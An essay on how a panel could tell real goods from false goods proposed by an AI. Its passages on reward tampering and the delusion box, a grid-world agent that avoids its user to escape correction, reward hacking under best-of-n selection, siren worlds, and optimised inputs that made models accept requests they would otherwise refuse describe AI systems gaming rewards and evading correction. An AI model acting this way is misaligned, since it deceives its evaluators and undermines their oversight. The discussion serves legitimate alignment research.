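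### An adviser who knows everything

Some philosophers try to avoid captured judges by imagining an ideal one. According to *full-information theories*, what is good for people depends on what they would want if they knew everything relevant. In a passage quoted in Metapsychology's *Facts, Values, and Norms*, Peter Railton imagines giving a person, A, complete information and unlimited powers of thought and imagination. The improved person, A+, then says what he would want the ordinary A to want. Railton relies on this advice, rather than on what A+ wants for himself, because the two have different needs. *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, a LessWrong post co-written by crazy88, points out that A may need to look up when a film starts, while A+ has no wish to because he already knows.

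Such an adviser seems ideal for judging an unfamiliar state, because A+ would know what the programme feels like, what it does to people over 20 years, and what A would miss by refusing.

In *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), David Sobel argues that relying on a fully informed adviser is unworkable. Some lives, he thinks, can be judged only by living them, and living one can make it impossible to experience another without bias. Someone who has spent years in the programme can't then experience ordinary friendship as someone who has known nothing else would. The adviser would therefore have to live each life, forget it before starting the next, and recover all the memories at the end. But remembering a life from a new point of view is different from living it, and the adviser might no longer be able to feel what made it good.

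Sobel also points out that the outlook of A+, the fully informed version of a person A, would change over time, so A could get conflicting advice from different versions of A+. An A+ who had known a far better existence might also see an ordinary life as we would see our own after severe brain damage, and conclude that A would be better off dead. Enthusiasts for a new state might likewise dismiss their old lives because the contrast seems so large to them, even if those lives were perfectly good.

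Connie Rosati (1995) doubts that an adviser could fully appreciate two very different lives and still prefer one. In a review of her paper, Norlin (1995) explains that choosing between a life of sympathy for others and a life of resolute insensitivity means choosing which feelings to develop, whereas choosing between two flavours of ice cream leaves your tastes unchanged. Appreciating either life normally requires being a certain sort of person, so an adviser who could fully appreciate both would be so adaptable that they had no personality left on which to base a preference. Norlin replies that Rosati doesn't prove such an adviser impossible, and that a theory could require only as much knowledge as the person is capable of having.

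Another reply, suggested in the LessWrong post, is to replace the single adviser with a parliament of many simulated versions of the person, who have developed along different paths and who vote and bargain. No single version has to hold all the experiences. But somebody must decide which versions to include, and the post concedes that if most possible lives would drive the person insane, random selection could lead to "a vote by the mad". If the programme captures everyone who joins, every version with experience of it will vote in favour.

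In a comment on the post, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines a version of himself who is addicted to heroin and thinks heroin is a great idea. He doesn't want that enthusiasm to count as a reason to give him heroin, and would rather judge the lives he might lead by his present values. This standard rules out heroin, but it would also tend to reject new goods. The orphan brought up in a monastery might judge a cook's life by a monk's values and never leave.

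I think Sobel and Rosati are right that nobody could compare such lives perfectly. That is a serious problem for a definition of well-being, but less serious for a panel, which only needs judges who are better than the ones it has. The writer Gwern similarly says in *Against utilitarianism* that Sobel's argument is much weaker if the judge is allowed to make mistakes.

### Better witnesses

People who have left the state have lived both in it and out of it, and they no longer have a daily habit to defend. But those who leave are usually those who liked it least or suffered most, and someone who gave up a great deal to get out may need to believe that it was worthless. Others may still crave it, since sensitised wanting can last for years. The most useful testimony comes from people who left for unrelated reasons, such as a volunteer whose employer moved her to another city.

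The panel could create more leavers of this kind by drawing lots. Suppose it picks 100 volunteers to stop for three months, 80 agree, and 50 of those 80 want to go back at the end. The panel should not report only 50 out of 80, because the 20 who refused to stop may be the most attached. The figure for all 100 is 70 per cent if all 20 would have wanted to return, and 50 per cent if none would. It also matters when the panel asks, because in the first week people may just be missing the sessions, and after a year they may have forgotten what was good about them.

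People who alternate between the programme and ordinary life, say a month at a time, have fresher memories of both. Their ratings can also show whether their preference depends on which one they are in at the time. If they prefer the programme during both kinds of month, that is better evidence than a single rating. If they prefer it only while using it, the panel faces a small-scale version of Sobel's problem of conflicting advisers, with no obvious reason to believe one verdict over the other. A month off may also be miserable only because of aftereffects from the month on.

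If people test a new activity by alternating months with and without it, those who can stop every other month are probably the least dependent on it, so their calm during the months off is little evidence of how everyone else would react. Some goods also can't be judged a month at a time. Nobody could learn much about parenthood by being a parent every other month, and a new form of friendship might likewise need years of unbroken commitment.

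*People with long experience of rival goods* include couples who have been happily married for decades and friends who have nursed each other through illness. They know what closeness can be, so they can compare the programme with something better than loneliness. They may also recognise parts of the experience it offers. Elizabeth Harman similarly argues that people who have cared for a much younger sibling already know something of what parenthood is like.

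People who have spent their lives on older pursuits are biased towards them. A lifelong lover of string quartets may be a poor judge of a new kind of music because he has learned to listen for the wrong things. Such people also have less to gain. A man with a good marriage and three old friends may truthfully report that a new programme adds nothing to his life, but a widow who has outlived her friends might still be right to join.

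The panel should give most weight to people who speak against their likely bias. If couples from long and happy marriages tried the programme for a month and said it gave them something they had never found at home, their praise would be stronger evidence than the same words from the 184. The panel should also give extra weight to an enthusiast who says, halfway through a month of daily sessions, that an evening with an old friend was better.

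## Telling a person who has learned from one who has been altered

A volunteer who praises the closeness programme after two months may have learned something about friendship, or the sessions may have changed how she responds to people without teaching her anything. Her praise would sound the same either way, and she may not know which happened.

Experience can teach people things that descriptions don't. The writer Christopher Hitchens thought waterboarding was an acceptable way to interrogate people, then agreed to undergo it and quickly changed his mind. He must already have known that it was very unpleasant, since interrogators use it for that reason, so it is hard to say exactly what he learned. Still, few people would conclude that the experience had distorted his judgment, though many would if an hour of bliss had changed his mind as quickly.

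### Two routes to a higher rating

A proposal can raise someone's rating of their life by changing the life or by changing the person who rates it. In a causal diagram, the first route runs from the proposal through the life to the rating, and the second runs from the proposal through the person rating it to the rating.

Let *R*(*s*; *θ*) be the rating that a person with standards *θ* gives to a state *s*. If the programme moves a volunteer from state *s*₀ to *s*₁ and her standards from *θ*₀ to *θ*₁, the change in her rating splits into two parts:

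*R*(*s*₁; *θ*₁) − *R*(*s*₀; *θ*₀) = [*R*(*s*₁; *θ*₀) − *R*(*s*₀; *θ*₀)] + [*R*(*s*₁; *θ*₁) − *R*(*s*₁; *θ*₀)]

The first bracket is the gain by her old standards, and the second is the gain from the change in her standards. Suppose she rated her social life at 60 before she joined and rates it at 90 now. If she would rate her present social life at 65 by her old standards, then 5 points of the increase came from changes in her social life and 25 from the change in her standards.

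Nobody can observe the 65, because the person with the old standards never lived the new life. But the panel can find out whether a volunteer's standards have moved by asking her to rate the same thing twice. It could show her a film of two friends talking before she joins and again two months later. Since the film is the same, a rise in her rating of their closeness from 50 to 70 would show that her standards have changed.

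A change in how someone rates the same experience is not alarming by itself. A music student will also rate the same recording differently after a year of lessons. Learning and tampering can both change how a person evaluates things, so the panel needs a way to tell them apart.

### The delusion box

Researchers who study artificial agents have described in some detail how the second route can go wrong. In 2011 Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau imagined a *delusion box*, a device that lets an agent rewrite its own observations. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) represents the box as a function *d* that the agent chooses. When the environment sends an observation *o*ₑ, the agent receives *d*(*o*ₑ).

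Ring and Orseau argued that an agent seeking reward will use the delusion box, because the box can show it the maximum reward at every step. They thought an agent that seeks to predict its observations would use it too, since the box's output is easier to predict than the world. But an agent that seeks knowledge would not consistently use it. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) explains that such an agent may learn more from an environment it can't predict than from the output of code it supplied itself. These arguments fall short of full proofs, but they suggest asking whether someone joins the programme to feel understood, which a delusion box could provide, or to find out what other people are like, which it could not.

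An agent can also corrupt the reward itself. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) distinguishes an inner reward from the reward the agent observes after any tampering. If the agent sets its sensor to always report 1, it observes 1 whatever the inner reward is. The volunteers are in a similar position if the programme acts directly on their feelings, because they notice how close they feel but have no separate measure of how close they are.

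In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) analyze both kinds of tampering together. An agent can tamper with the information its reward function receives, as in the delusion box, or with the reward function itself. The paper gives virtual reality as a human example of the first and pleasure-giving drugs as an example of the second. Its causal diagrams show that an agent can have a reason to influence something for the sake of reward only if that thing lies on a path from the agent's actions to its rewards. Designers can therefore prevent tampering by removing the path instead of guarding every sensor against the agent.

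Bill Hibbard proposed one remedy for tampering with information, which is to base an agent's reward on what it believes about the world. Everitt and colleagues illustrate the problem with an agent that earns reward for diamonds in view and can, in effect, tape pictures of diamonds to its camera. After doing so, the agent still has the information to work out where the real diamonds are, so a reward based on its beliefs need not rise. The remedy works only if the reward function reads those beliefs correctly. Asking volunteers what they believe about their partners, as well as how the evening felt, relies on the same idea.

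### Judging by present standards

The remedy for tampering with the reward function is to have the agent judge every plan by its current reward function. If an agent that values diamonds considers rewriting itself to value gravel, it scores that plan by how many diamonds it would yield, so the plan gets a low score.

Everitt and colleagues show what can follow in a small grid world where an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. Its makers want diamonds, but its initial reward function mistakenly favours rocks. If the agent passes its user, the user corrects the mistake. It can also step on switches that change the reward for each kind of object. What it does depends on how it plans:

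| How the agent plans | What it does |
|---|---|
| Maximises whatever reward it will receive | Switches on reward for both objects and collects both |
| Uses its present reward function and foresees changes to it | Avoids the user and the switches, and collects rocks |
| Uses its present reward function and ignores the prospect of change | Neither avoids the user nor touches the switches, and ends up collecting diamonds |
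| Tries to learn what its makers intended | Goes straight to the user if it trusts the correction, then collects diamonds |

The second agent is protected from correction as well as tampering. It foresees that it would stop collecting rocks after meeting the user, which would be a loss by its present standards.

Yudkowsky's rule of judging possible lives by present values would, if applied strictly, keep people from outgrowing their tastes and prejudices. A child who loved only sweet food would refuse to develop a taste for anything bitter, since it would lead to fewer sweets. A man brought up to despise foreigners would avoid befriending one if he foresaw that the friendship would change his mind.

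Everitt and colleagues note that the choice between the second and third agents depends on whether it matters more to protect the reward function from accidents or to let the user change it. The third looks like a better model because it plans by its present standards without defending them, but a person who never defended their standards would be open to influence from a drug dealer as well as a wise friend. The grid world also contains a user who knows which objects are valuable, whereas people have no such authority to consult when they wonder whether a new taste is an improvement.

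Everitt and colleagues describe another design, which is closer to what a panel could do. The agent works out and uses the reward function it would have had if it had followed a fixed, harmless policy. This may show what a user would want if nobody had manipulated them. For the programme, a randomly chosen comparison group would show what the volunteers would probably value if they had never joined. However, Everitt and colleagues point out that such an agent may ignore a real correction if the user would not have made it under the harmless policy. The comparison group would likewise lack any value that people can learn only from the programme.

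### When a change of standards is legitimate

The philosopher L. W. Sumner offers one way to separate good changes from bad. In *Welfare, Happiness, and Ethics* (1996), he argues that people are well off when they are satisfied with their lives and their satisfaction is authentic, meaning both informed and autonomous. Nozick's deceived husband is not informed, and someone whose contentment comes from indoctrination is not autonomous. Every upbringing shapes what people value, so Sumner's test of autonomy is, roughly, whether the process left people able to criticise the values it gave them.

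The information condition has a weakness. For Sumner, a fact matters if learning it would change how satisfied the person is. If the deceived husband discovered the truth and decided that his marriage had still been good, Sumner would accept his verdict. *Authentic Happiness* (Bognar 2010) argues that Sumner's conditions lead to an extreme form of subjectivism. This is a problem for the panel because a false good might make its users indifferent to bad news. They would hear every fact about the programme, remain satisfied, and count as informed. The panel would still need the autonomy condition to check whether the programme had damaged their ability to criticise it.

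In her account of gradual apprenticeship, which she calls *aspiration*, Agnes Callard describes in more detail how legitimate change happens. Suppose a student takes a music appreciation class because she suspects that there is more in classical music than she can hear. She knows that her grasp of its value is partial, so she treats her boredom during a symphony as a possible failing of her own and welcomes correction from people who hear more.

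This explains how someone can rationally seek a value they don't yet have, which the agent guarding its reward function can't do. It doesn't guarantee that the value is real. A recruit to a cult may also start with a dim sense of something important, blame himself for his doubts and welcome correction from more advanced members. But the music student's teacher can point to a theme that returns in another key, and someone who doesn't love music can confirm this by checking the score.

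These accounts suggest three marks of learning. People who have learned can give reasons that even people who don't share their enthusiasm can check. They get better at telling cases apart, as the student does when she hears that one performance is more precise than another. They also keep their new judgment after they find out how they came to hold it.

### Insights produced on demand

Psychologists have created a small version of this problem in the laboratory. When people solve a puzzle with a sudden "aha", the answer feels certain, and it is more often right than an answer that comes without one. Researchers can use puzzles to induce the feeling and see what else it makes people believe.

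Laukkonen, Kaveladze and colleagues (2020), in *The dark side of Eureka*, gave 300 people statements in which one word was an anagram, such as "The Cocos Islands are part of idnionsea" (they belong to Australia). Warren (2019) explains in *Eureka moments have a "dark side"* that each person saw 26 statements, half of them false, and had 20 seconds to solve each anagram. They solved about 60 per cent and reported an aha moment on 39 per cent of trials. People rated statements as more true when they had solved the anagram, even if the statement was false. The effect was particularly strong, at 0.63 standard deviations, when they also had an aha moment.

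In a larger project, *Irrelevant insights make worldviews ring true*, Laukkonen, Kaveladze and colleagues (2022) tested claims that are hard to prove or refute, such as "Free will is a powerful illusion". They recruited two samples of 1,500 American adults, and some participants in each had to unscramble the last word of every claim. On a truth scale from 1 to 12, the first sample gave an average of 7.21 to claims that came with an aha moment and 6.35 to those that didn't. In the second sample, the averages were 7.34 and 6.52. The effect sizes of 0.23 and 0.25 are small, but solving an anagram is also a very minor insight.

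The researchers could not randomly assign ahas, and people reported them after rating the claim, so a claim that seemed true may have made its last word more satisfying to find. A further experiment helps to rule this out. Some people solved the anagram as part of the claim, while others solved it alone and saw the claim ten seconds later. The first group's ratings averaged 6.94 and the second's 5.98, and in the second group an aha no longer made a detectable difference to the ratings. The delay alone may not explain the gap, because the second group also did not complete the sentence themselves.

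In these studies the anagrams had no bearing on whether the claims were true, but in *Eliciting false insights with semantic priming*, Grimmer, Laukkonen and colleagues (2022) induced ahas for wrong answers. They showed 150 students lists of related words, such as "flowerpot", "shovel" and "seedling", followed by several anagrams. One anagram was a trap that looked like a scrambled "gardener" but was a scrambled "endanger". Students had an aha with a wrong answer on 37 per cent of the traps and on 7 to 9 per cent of the other anagrams. On a scale from 1 to 10, they rated the intensity of the false insights at 5.81 and the true ones at 6.12, a difference too small to distinguish them reliably in a single case.

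In a second experiment with 150 people online, the traps produced false insights on 24 per cent of trials when people saw both the related words and the misleading arrangement of letters. When they saw only one of these, the rate was 12 per cent or less, about the same as when they saw neither. A false insight seems to need an idea already in the person's mind and something that appears to confirm it. A volunteer has both after reading that the programme reveals a nameless closeness and then feeling something odd during a session.

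### How the marks fare

Checkable reasons easily expose the false "gardener", because anyone can count the letters and find an "r" too many. They are less useful for claims about free will, which the researchers chose because nobody could settle them. Claims about the value of an unfamiliar state may be just as hard to settle. *Towards psychedelic apprenticeship* discusses a more painful case. During psychedelic therapy, a woman with a scar on her hand might become convinced that her late mother burned her with a cigarette when she was a baby. The conviction may feel completely true, and much depends on whether she believes it. A hospital record or an older sibling's memory could help her check it, but more introspection probably could not.

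The second mark, the ability to tell cases apart, works better on the 2020 experiment. Solving an anagram raised people's ratings of false statements as well as true ones, so it made them more believing without making them better at telling true from false. But a heroin user may become an excellent judge of heroin, so this ability is good evidence of learning only if the differences matter outside the experience.

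Value judgments may be especially open to this kind of inflation. In *The Aha! Glow*, McGuinness, Schooler and colleagues (2026) reanalysed diaries in which 53 professional writers and 45 physicists recorded their most creative idea each day for two weeks. When participants rated the same ideas again six months later, the writers' aha ideas had fallen from 5.07 to 4.59 on a 7-point scale, while the physicists' had risen from 3.98 to 4.45. Ideas without an aha gained value in both groups. McGuinness and colleagues suggest that physicists' feelings of insight stay accurate because, unlike writers, they usually work on problems with a right answer, but the two groups also differed in age, sex and much else. In a follow-up experiment with 100 people, the strength of an insight predicted people's ratings of their own creative ideas much better than it predicted independent judges' ratings.

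A proposed way of living is more like a story than an equation, so the panel should expect some glow. The writers' glow faded over six months, but they weren't repeating their insight every evening, whereas the volunteers renew their glow for three hours a day.

The third mark needs the most care. In *The illusion of insight*, Grimmer, Tangen and colleagues (2023) warned some of their 255 participants about the trap anagrams. Simple warnings made no difference, and a detailed explanation of the trick reduced false insights only slightly. So a misleading feeling can persist even after a person learns what produced it, just as two lines in an optical illusion still look unequal after people measure them. But people who have measured the lines stop believing they are unequal. The panel should therefore ask whether volunteers still hold the belief once they understand its cause, and give little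 weight to whether the feeling persists.

Real learning can also lack this mark. A woman who realizes that she took up opera only to impress a man may feel foolish and give it up, although she had come to hear a great deal in it. Her learning was real even though her reason for starting was bad.

### Whether reflection or instinct should have the last word

All three marks depend on people reflecting, and not everyone trusts reflection. Wei Dai, who writes about AI safety, counts moral and philosophical reflection among the built-in human safety mechanisms. In an online discussion of his ideas, one reader argued instead that reflection can lead people almost anywhere and that instinct holds them back. Someone may have a grand theory that killing a whole class of people would bring about a golden age, and only a gut feeling that this is wrong.

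Dai replied that instincts develop from a narrow range of situations and can't be trusted outside it. If a computer game accidentally evolved creatures that seemed sentient, instinct would offer little guidance on whether the player may save the game and never resume it, or shut it down if identical creatures are living in other copies. Keeping it running isn't automatically the safe choice either, since that could waste resources that might do more good elsewhere. Dai agreed that reflection often goes wrong, and later suggested using instinct and reflection as checks on each other.

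That suggestion is the most useful for the panel, because instinct tends to fail when faced with a superstimulus and reflection when faced with a clever argument. Dai's reply also suggests when instinct deserves more weight. A volunteer may find the programme creepy only because it is unfamiliar. But her unease about skipping a visit to her mother in hospital for a session concerns a situation people have always faced, and no theory about a higher form of closeness should easily override it. The panel should record such objections before people join, because months of sessions could change both their instincts and their theories.

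### The marks applied to the closeness programme

To look for better discrimination, researchers could show volunteers 20 short films of pairs talking, in which ten pairs are old friends and ten met that morning. Volunteers would rate how close each pair is before they join and again after two months. With invented numbers, the average ratings might be:

| | Old friends | New acquaintances | Gap |
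|---|---|---|---|
| Before joining | 60 | 50 | 10 |
| Afterwards, if they have learned | 70 | 40 | 30 |
| Afterwards, if they have only become more enthusiastic | 85 | 78 | 7 |

Volunteers rate old friends more highly than before in both outcomes, so a questionnaire only about friends would not distinguish the two. The comparison group should watch the films too, because practice alone might widen the gap.

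To get reasons it can check, the panel could ask volunteers what they now notice that they used to miss. One might say that she can tell when her sister is worried before her sister mentions it. The sister could keep a private diary of her worries, which researchers could then compare with the volunteer's guesses. A volunteer who can say only that everything feels deeper may be right, but the panel can't check her claim.

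The third mark has to be tested away from the sessions. Once a volunteer has been away for two weeks, researchers could explain to her how the light and sound affect people, then ask whether she still believes what she came to believe about her partners. The explanation would need to be detailed, since general warnings didn't help the people solving anagrams. If the AI can't explain the method in terms that volunteers understand, the panel can't use this mark.

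Suppose a volunteer hears the explanation and says she no longer thinks her partners understand her unusually well, but she still loves the sessions. She has learned nothing about friendship, and her earlier praise is no longer evidence that she had found a new kind of friendship. She may still have found a pleasure worth having. An antidepressant can also make people rate their whole lives more highly without teaching them anything, and patients who recover from depression are better off for it. The panel would have to judge her sessions as it would judge the drug, by how they affect the rest of her life.

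## Why a wider search turns up more false goods

So far the panel has judged a single programme without asking how the AI chose it. The AI might have predicted how people would rate a million possible programmes and proposed the one with the highest predicted rating. If so, a high rating from the panel is weaker evidence that the programme is good, because a search for what people rate highest also finds the programmes that are best at misleading them.

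### Siren worlds and marketing worlds

Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, made this argument in 2014. He imagines an evil AI whose only power is to choose possible future worlds and show them to human inspectors. If the inspectors approve of a world, it comes about exactly as shown.

Armstrong's term "inspection criteria" covers the inspectors' values, their ways of following up a first impression, their measures and summaries, and any clever plan they have for finding out what is really going on. However good these criteria are, they are much simpler than a whole world, so a world can satisfy all of them and still be terrible in ways that nobody checks, and the AI looks for such a world.

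Armstrong calls the result a *siren world*, a world whose appeal hides great harm. It need not look pleasant at first. The one he thinks would fool him seems complicated, wrong and frightening, with a hint of something more. The longer he studies it, the more he feels he is learning what goodness means, and every doubt turns into confirmation. A student slowly learning to hear a symphony might describe the experience in similar words.

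Armstrong then removes the evil AI from the story. Any siren world it could have designed was already among the possible worlds, so a thorough enough search using the same criteria would find it. This can happen without anyone intending harm, though an AI that wants to deceive people would find such a world faster.

Siren worlds may be rare, since they need both the harm and the machinery to conceal it. Armstrong also worries about *marketing worlds*, which hide no deliberate evil but are optimised only to appeal. Happy people don't constantly show that they are happy, so if inspectors rate worlds by visible signs of happiness, a world of puppets that smile on command will score higher than a world of happy people who are left alone.

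### How the odds change with the size of the search

Suppose that one candidate in 10,000 is a real good, one in a million is a false good, and the rest fail the panel's criteria. Suppose also that the AI draws candidates independently and at random, and that a false good always outscores a real one. If *f* is the share of false goods, the chance that *N* candidates include at least one is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*N*. For a million candidates that is about 63 per cent, which is also the chance that the top scorer is a false good.

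The same million candidates contain, on average, about 100 real goods and one false one. If the panel picked at random from those that passed, it would get a false good only about 1 per cent of the time, but picking the candidate with the highest score makes a false good more likely.

| Candidates searched | Top scorer is real | Top scorer is false | Nothing passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 63% | 1% | 36% |
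| 100,000 | 90% | 10% | under 0.1% |
| 1,000,000 | 37% | 63% | under 0.1% |
| 10,000,000 | under 0.1% | over 99.9% | under 0.1% |

The chance that the top-scoring candidate is real peaks at about 95 per cent, after roughly 46,000 candidates. If accepting a false good would do ten times as much harm as a real one would do good, the AI should stop at about 22,000, even though this leaves an 11 per cent chance of finding nothing.

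An extra check lowers the risk of choosing a false good, but a wider search can raise it again. Suppose the panel adds a check that passes nine in ten real goods and one in ten false ones. If the panel runs it once, on the winner of the million-candidate search, a winner that passes has a 16 per cent chance of being false, down from 63 per cent. But the AI could instead build the check into its search and keep looking for the highest scorer that also passes. One candidate in ten million is a false good that passes everything, so after ten million candidates the risk is back to 63 per cent.

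### What the critics reject

In the online discussion of Armstrong's argument, one critic rejected the assumption that false goods outscore real ones. The critic agreed that the most appealing world probably isn't the one with the most true worth, but said that doesn't make it worse than average. If appeal and worth were unrelated among the worlds that pass, the top scorer would be as good as a random pick, and in the example it would be false 1 per cent of the time however long the search. It might even be better than a random pick, since people choose their criteria to track worth.

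The critic also suspected that Armstrong's alternatives had a hidden advantage. One of them is to consider only the worlds that people could reach through 25 yes-or-no decisions, about 33 million in all. People tend to steer towards worlds they want, so realistic worlds already reflect human values, unlike worlds drawn from every possibility.

Another commenter defended the assumption. Among worlds in general, seeming good is correlated with being good. But as a world approaches the best possible, real improvements become harder to find, while exploiting a human bias stays about as easy. Exploiting the bias may then be the easiest way to raise the score. The commenter conceded that the highest-scoring world could still be very good.

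A wider search can make false goods a problem even when they are rare. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example in which a language model produces one of two ordinary answers 98 per cent of the time, with acceptability of 0.9 and 0.6. The other 2 per cent of the time it produces a "hack" with acceptability of 0.4, which earns the highest reward because of an irrelevant feature. The reward looks informative because it ranks the two ordinary answers correctly, but a system that kept the highest-scoring of 10 drafts would choose the hack 18 per cent of the time, rising to 87 per cent with 100 drafts.

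### Goodhart's law and ordinary error

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975, in a discussion of monetary policy, that statistical regularities tend to break down when people use them for control. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes four ways this can happen, following David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant. In *regressional* Goodhart, the measure matches the goal imperfectly, as when a basketball team picks players by height alone. In *extremal* Goodhart, optimisation goes beyond the range in which the measure tracked the goal. In *causal* Goodhart, raising the measure does not advance the goal. For example, close friends laugh a lot, but an AI could make people laugh more with nitrous oxide without bringing them closer. In *adversarial* Goodhart, another agent games the measure.

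The regressional case has an exact formula, which Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton use in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Let a candidate's score be its true value *V* plus an independent error *ε*, both normally distributed with an average of zero. The expected true value of a candidate that scores *s* is then

E[*V* | score = *s*] = *s* × Var(*V*) / (Var(*V*) + Var(*ε*))

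The fraction is the share of the variance in scores that comes from true value. If true value and error vary equally, the fraction is one half, and a candidate that scores 40 points above average has a true value about 20 points above average. If the error has twice the standard deviation of true value, and so four times the variance, the same candidate's true value is about 8 points above average.

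A panel that knew these variances could correct for the error. Its best choice would still be the top scorer, and a wider search would still find better candidates. If all errors were of this kind, Armstrong's worry would be mistaken.

Gao and colleagues' experiments show that not all of them behave like this. The team optimised language models against a *reward model*, a network trained to predict how good an answer is, and used a separate "gold" model to stand in for true quality. The gold score rose at first and then fell, which the formula doesn't allow. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to extremal Goodhart. If longer answers were always better in the training data, a reward model may learn that longer is better without limit, much as a pigeon showing peak shift prefers a square larger than any that brought it food.

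### When a few errors are very large

Whether a wider search helps depends heavily on how common very large errors are. A *heavy-tailed* error takes extreme values much more often than a normally distributed one.

In an invented example, half of all candidates have a true value of 10 and the other half are worthless, with a value of 0. To score 100, a good candidate needs an error of 90 and a worthless one needs an error of 100. If errors are normal with a standard deviation of 10, an error of 90 is over 13,000 times as likely as an error of 100, so a candidate that scores 100 is almost certainly good. If errors follow the heavy-tailed Cauchy distribution, an error of 90 is only 1.2 times as likely, so the candidate is only slightly more likely to be good than worthless. With Laplace errors, the ratio is between these two. The table gives the chance that a candidate with a given score is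 good, using a scale of 10 for each kind of error.

| Kind of error | Score of 15 | Score of 30 | Score of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 73% | 92% | over 99.9% |
| Laplace | 73% | 73% | 73% |
| Heavy-tailed (Cauchy) | 72% | 67% | 55% |

The three cases are almost the same at a score of 15. Familiar practices score about that high, so a panel that tested its questionnaire on them would find it equally reliable in all three cases and learn nothing about a candidate that scores 100.

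Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved the general result. If the error is independent of true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail, then as the required score rises, the expected true value of the candidates that reach it falls back to that of a candidate picked at random. If the error is independent and light-tailed, and true value has no upper limit, expected true value grows without limit. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, proved the pattern in the table for true values that have limits. Normal errors allow continued improvement, Laplace errors lead to a plateau, and heavy-tailed errors return the chosen candidate to the average.

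The independence assumption is hard to accept for false goods, because a false good gets its high score by acting on the evaluator. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which errors affect only mediocre candidates, so every very high score belongs to a mediocre candidate, even though the errors are normally distributed and not heavy-tailed. Gui and colleagues show that if normally distributed errors vary most among the worst candidates, choosing the top scorer can end up worse than choosing at random.

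Heavy tails can make this worse. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) analyses a case in which the largest errors go with the lowest true values, so expected true value falls towards its minimum as the required score rises. With one setting of the model, doubling the required score cuts expected true value to a quarter. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) warns that people may have to stop maximising a measure before doing so becomes harmful. This can happen even when the score agrees closely with true value on ordinary cases. A score that correlates with true value at 0.99 can still contain an independent error with a standard deviation 14 per cent as large as that of true value.

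A more optimistic result comes from *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026), which proves that for one class of heavy-tailed scores, picking the best of *n* answers avoids the most severe form of the problem, because the top score can grow only slowly with *n*. This limits how quickly a wider search can make the problem worse, but it doesn't guarantee that the winner is good.

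Tests on actual reward models are fairly reassuring. Kwa and colleagues found that scores from two open models looked mostly light-tailed. They suspect that the fall in Gao and colleagues' experiments came from errors that depended on true value. Gui and colleagues tested 13 reward models on five kinds of task, with 32 answers to each question. In 59 of the 65 combinations, the top eighth of answers by score was at least as good as the average answer. The other six all involved writing code. One reward model did best when choosing between two answers and got worse with more, while three others did worse than chance with as few as two. Capping the number of answers raised the share of correct ones by about 9 percentage points across the six.

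But choosing among 32 answers is a far smaller search than looking through a million ways of living, and Gui and colleagues stress that a sample of one size can't show what happens in larger ones. They could also check whether a program worked, but the panel has no comparable way to check a new kind of friendship.

### Inputs that searches have found

In 2019 Carlos Ponce, Margaret Livingstone and colleagues searched for images that would make single neurons in a monkey's visual cortex fire as strongly as possible. They showed the monkey computer-generated images, recorded the neuron's response to each, combined features of the most effective ones, and repeated the process over many generations. Some of the resulting images made neurons fire more strongly than any of the natural pictures they tried. The researchers needed only the neuron's firing rate to guide the search, not a theory of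 what it responded to.

Richard Ren and colleagues at the Center for AI Safety did something similar to language models in 2026. Their study, *AI Wellbeing*, optimised text and images so that a model would choose them over other options. One winning text lists sunlight through leaves, children's laughter, fresh bread and a cup of tea, and ends "at peace, now, in this moment, enough". In contrived settings, models chose texts like this over saving a human life. The Center's newsletter, *AISN #72*, adds that models preferred inputs about cosy afternoons to curing cancer. The images look like noise to people, but models described them as showing kittens, baby pandas and a smiling woman with a baby.

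Gioino (2026), in *Addiction, emotional distress, dread of dull tasks*, reports that models given repeated choices came to pick the option with the optimised input most of the time. They were also more likely to comply with requests they would normally refuse if researchers promised them more of that input.

It is doubtful that the models enjoyed any of this. In *Do bots feel bad?*, Williams (2026) explains that the researchers pasted pairs of conversations into a model's input as though it had taken part in them, then asked which had made it happier. Williams argues that the answers could reflect preference, value judgments or role-play instead of pleasure. The philosopher Jeff Sebo likewise told Gioino that a model may be playing a character and representing what a helpful assistant would feel.

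This doubt matters less for the panel, whose question is what happens when a search optimises expressed preferences. The search rewarded texts for being chosen, and these texts were chosen over options that matter far more, whatever the reason. Their content was also not exotic. People would find the list pleasant too, but few would let somebody die for it, so a different kind of evaluator could easily spot the mistake.

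These results do not show that similar inputs exist for people. A neuron's firing is not a preference, and a person's judgment depends on far more than one neuron's activity. Ren and colleagues could also question the same model thousands of times and adjust their images using its internal calculations. Nobody can do this to a person, though an AI might practise on a detailed model of one.

A study by Guy Gaziv, Michael Lee and James DiCarlo shows that practising on a model can reveal ways to influence people. They trained artificial image classifiers to resist small changes to pictures, then searched for larger changes that would make the classifiers label the pictures as a different object. The same changes altered what people reported seeing in pictures shown for up to 0.8 seconds, while random changes of the same size did not. The altered pictures were still much closer to the originals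 than two photographs typically are to each other. The study tested only quick judgments about pictures, which are very different from considered judgments about how to live.

### Whether human values break down in the same way

In 2018 Wei Dai argued that the danger extends beyond perception to human values. Machine-learning systems often fail when conditions change, or when somebody prepares an *adversarial example*, an input that looks ordinary to people but causes a serious error. Dai saw no reason to expect our values to be free of similar faults. They may make sense only under conditions close to familiar ones, and our judgments may be essentially random elsewhere.

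An AI that was sincerely trying to help could therefore do harm. While trying to find out what people most want, it might in effect search for adversarial examples to their values. It could offer options that some part of human motivation can't resist, such as stronger versions of video games. If somebody asked for help with a moral question, it could produce an argument that is extremely persuasive but wrong. Dai accepted that people would invent new addictions without AI, but expected AI to speed this up so much that people couldn't learn to handle the results in time.

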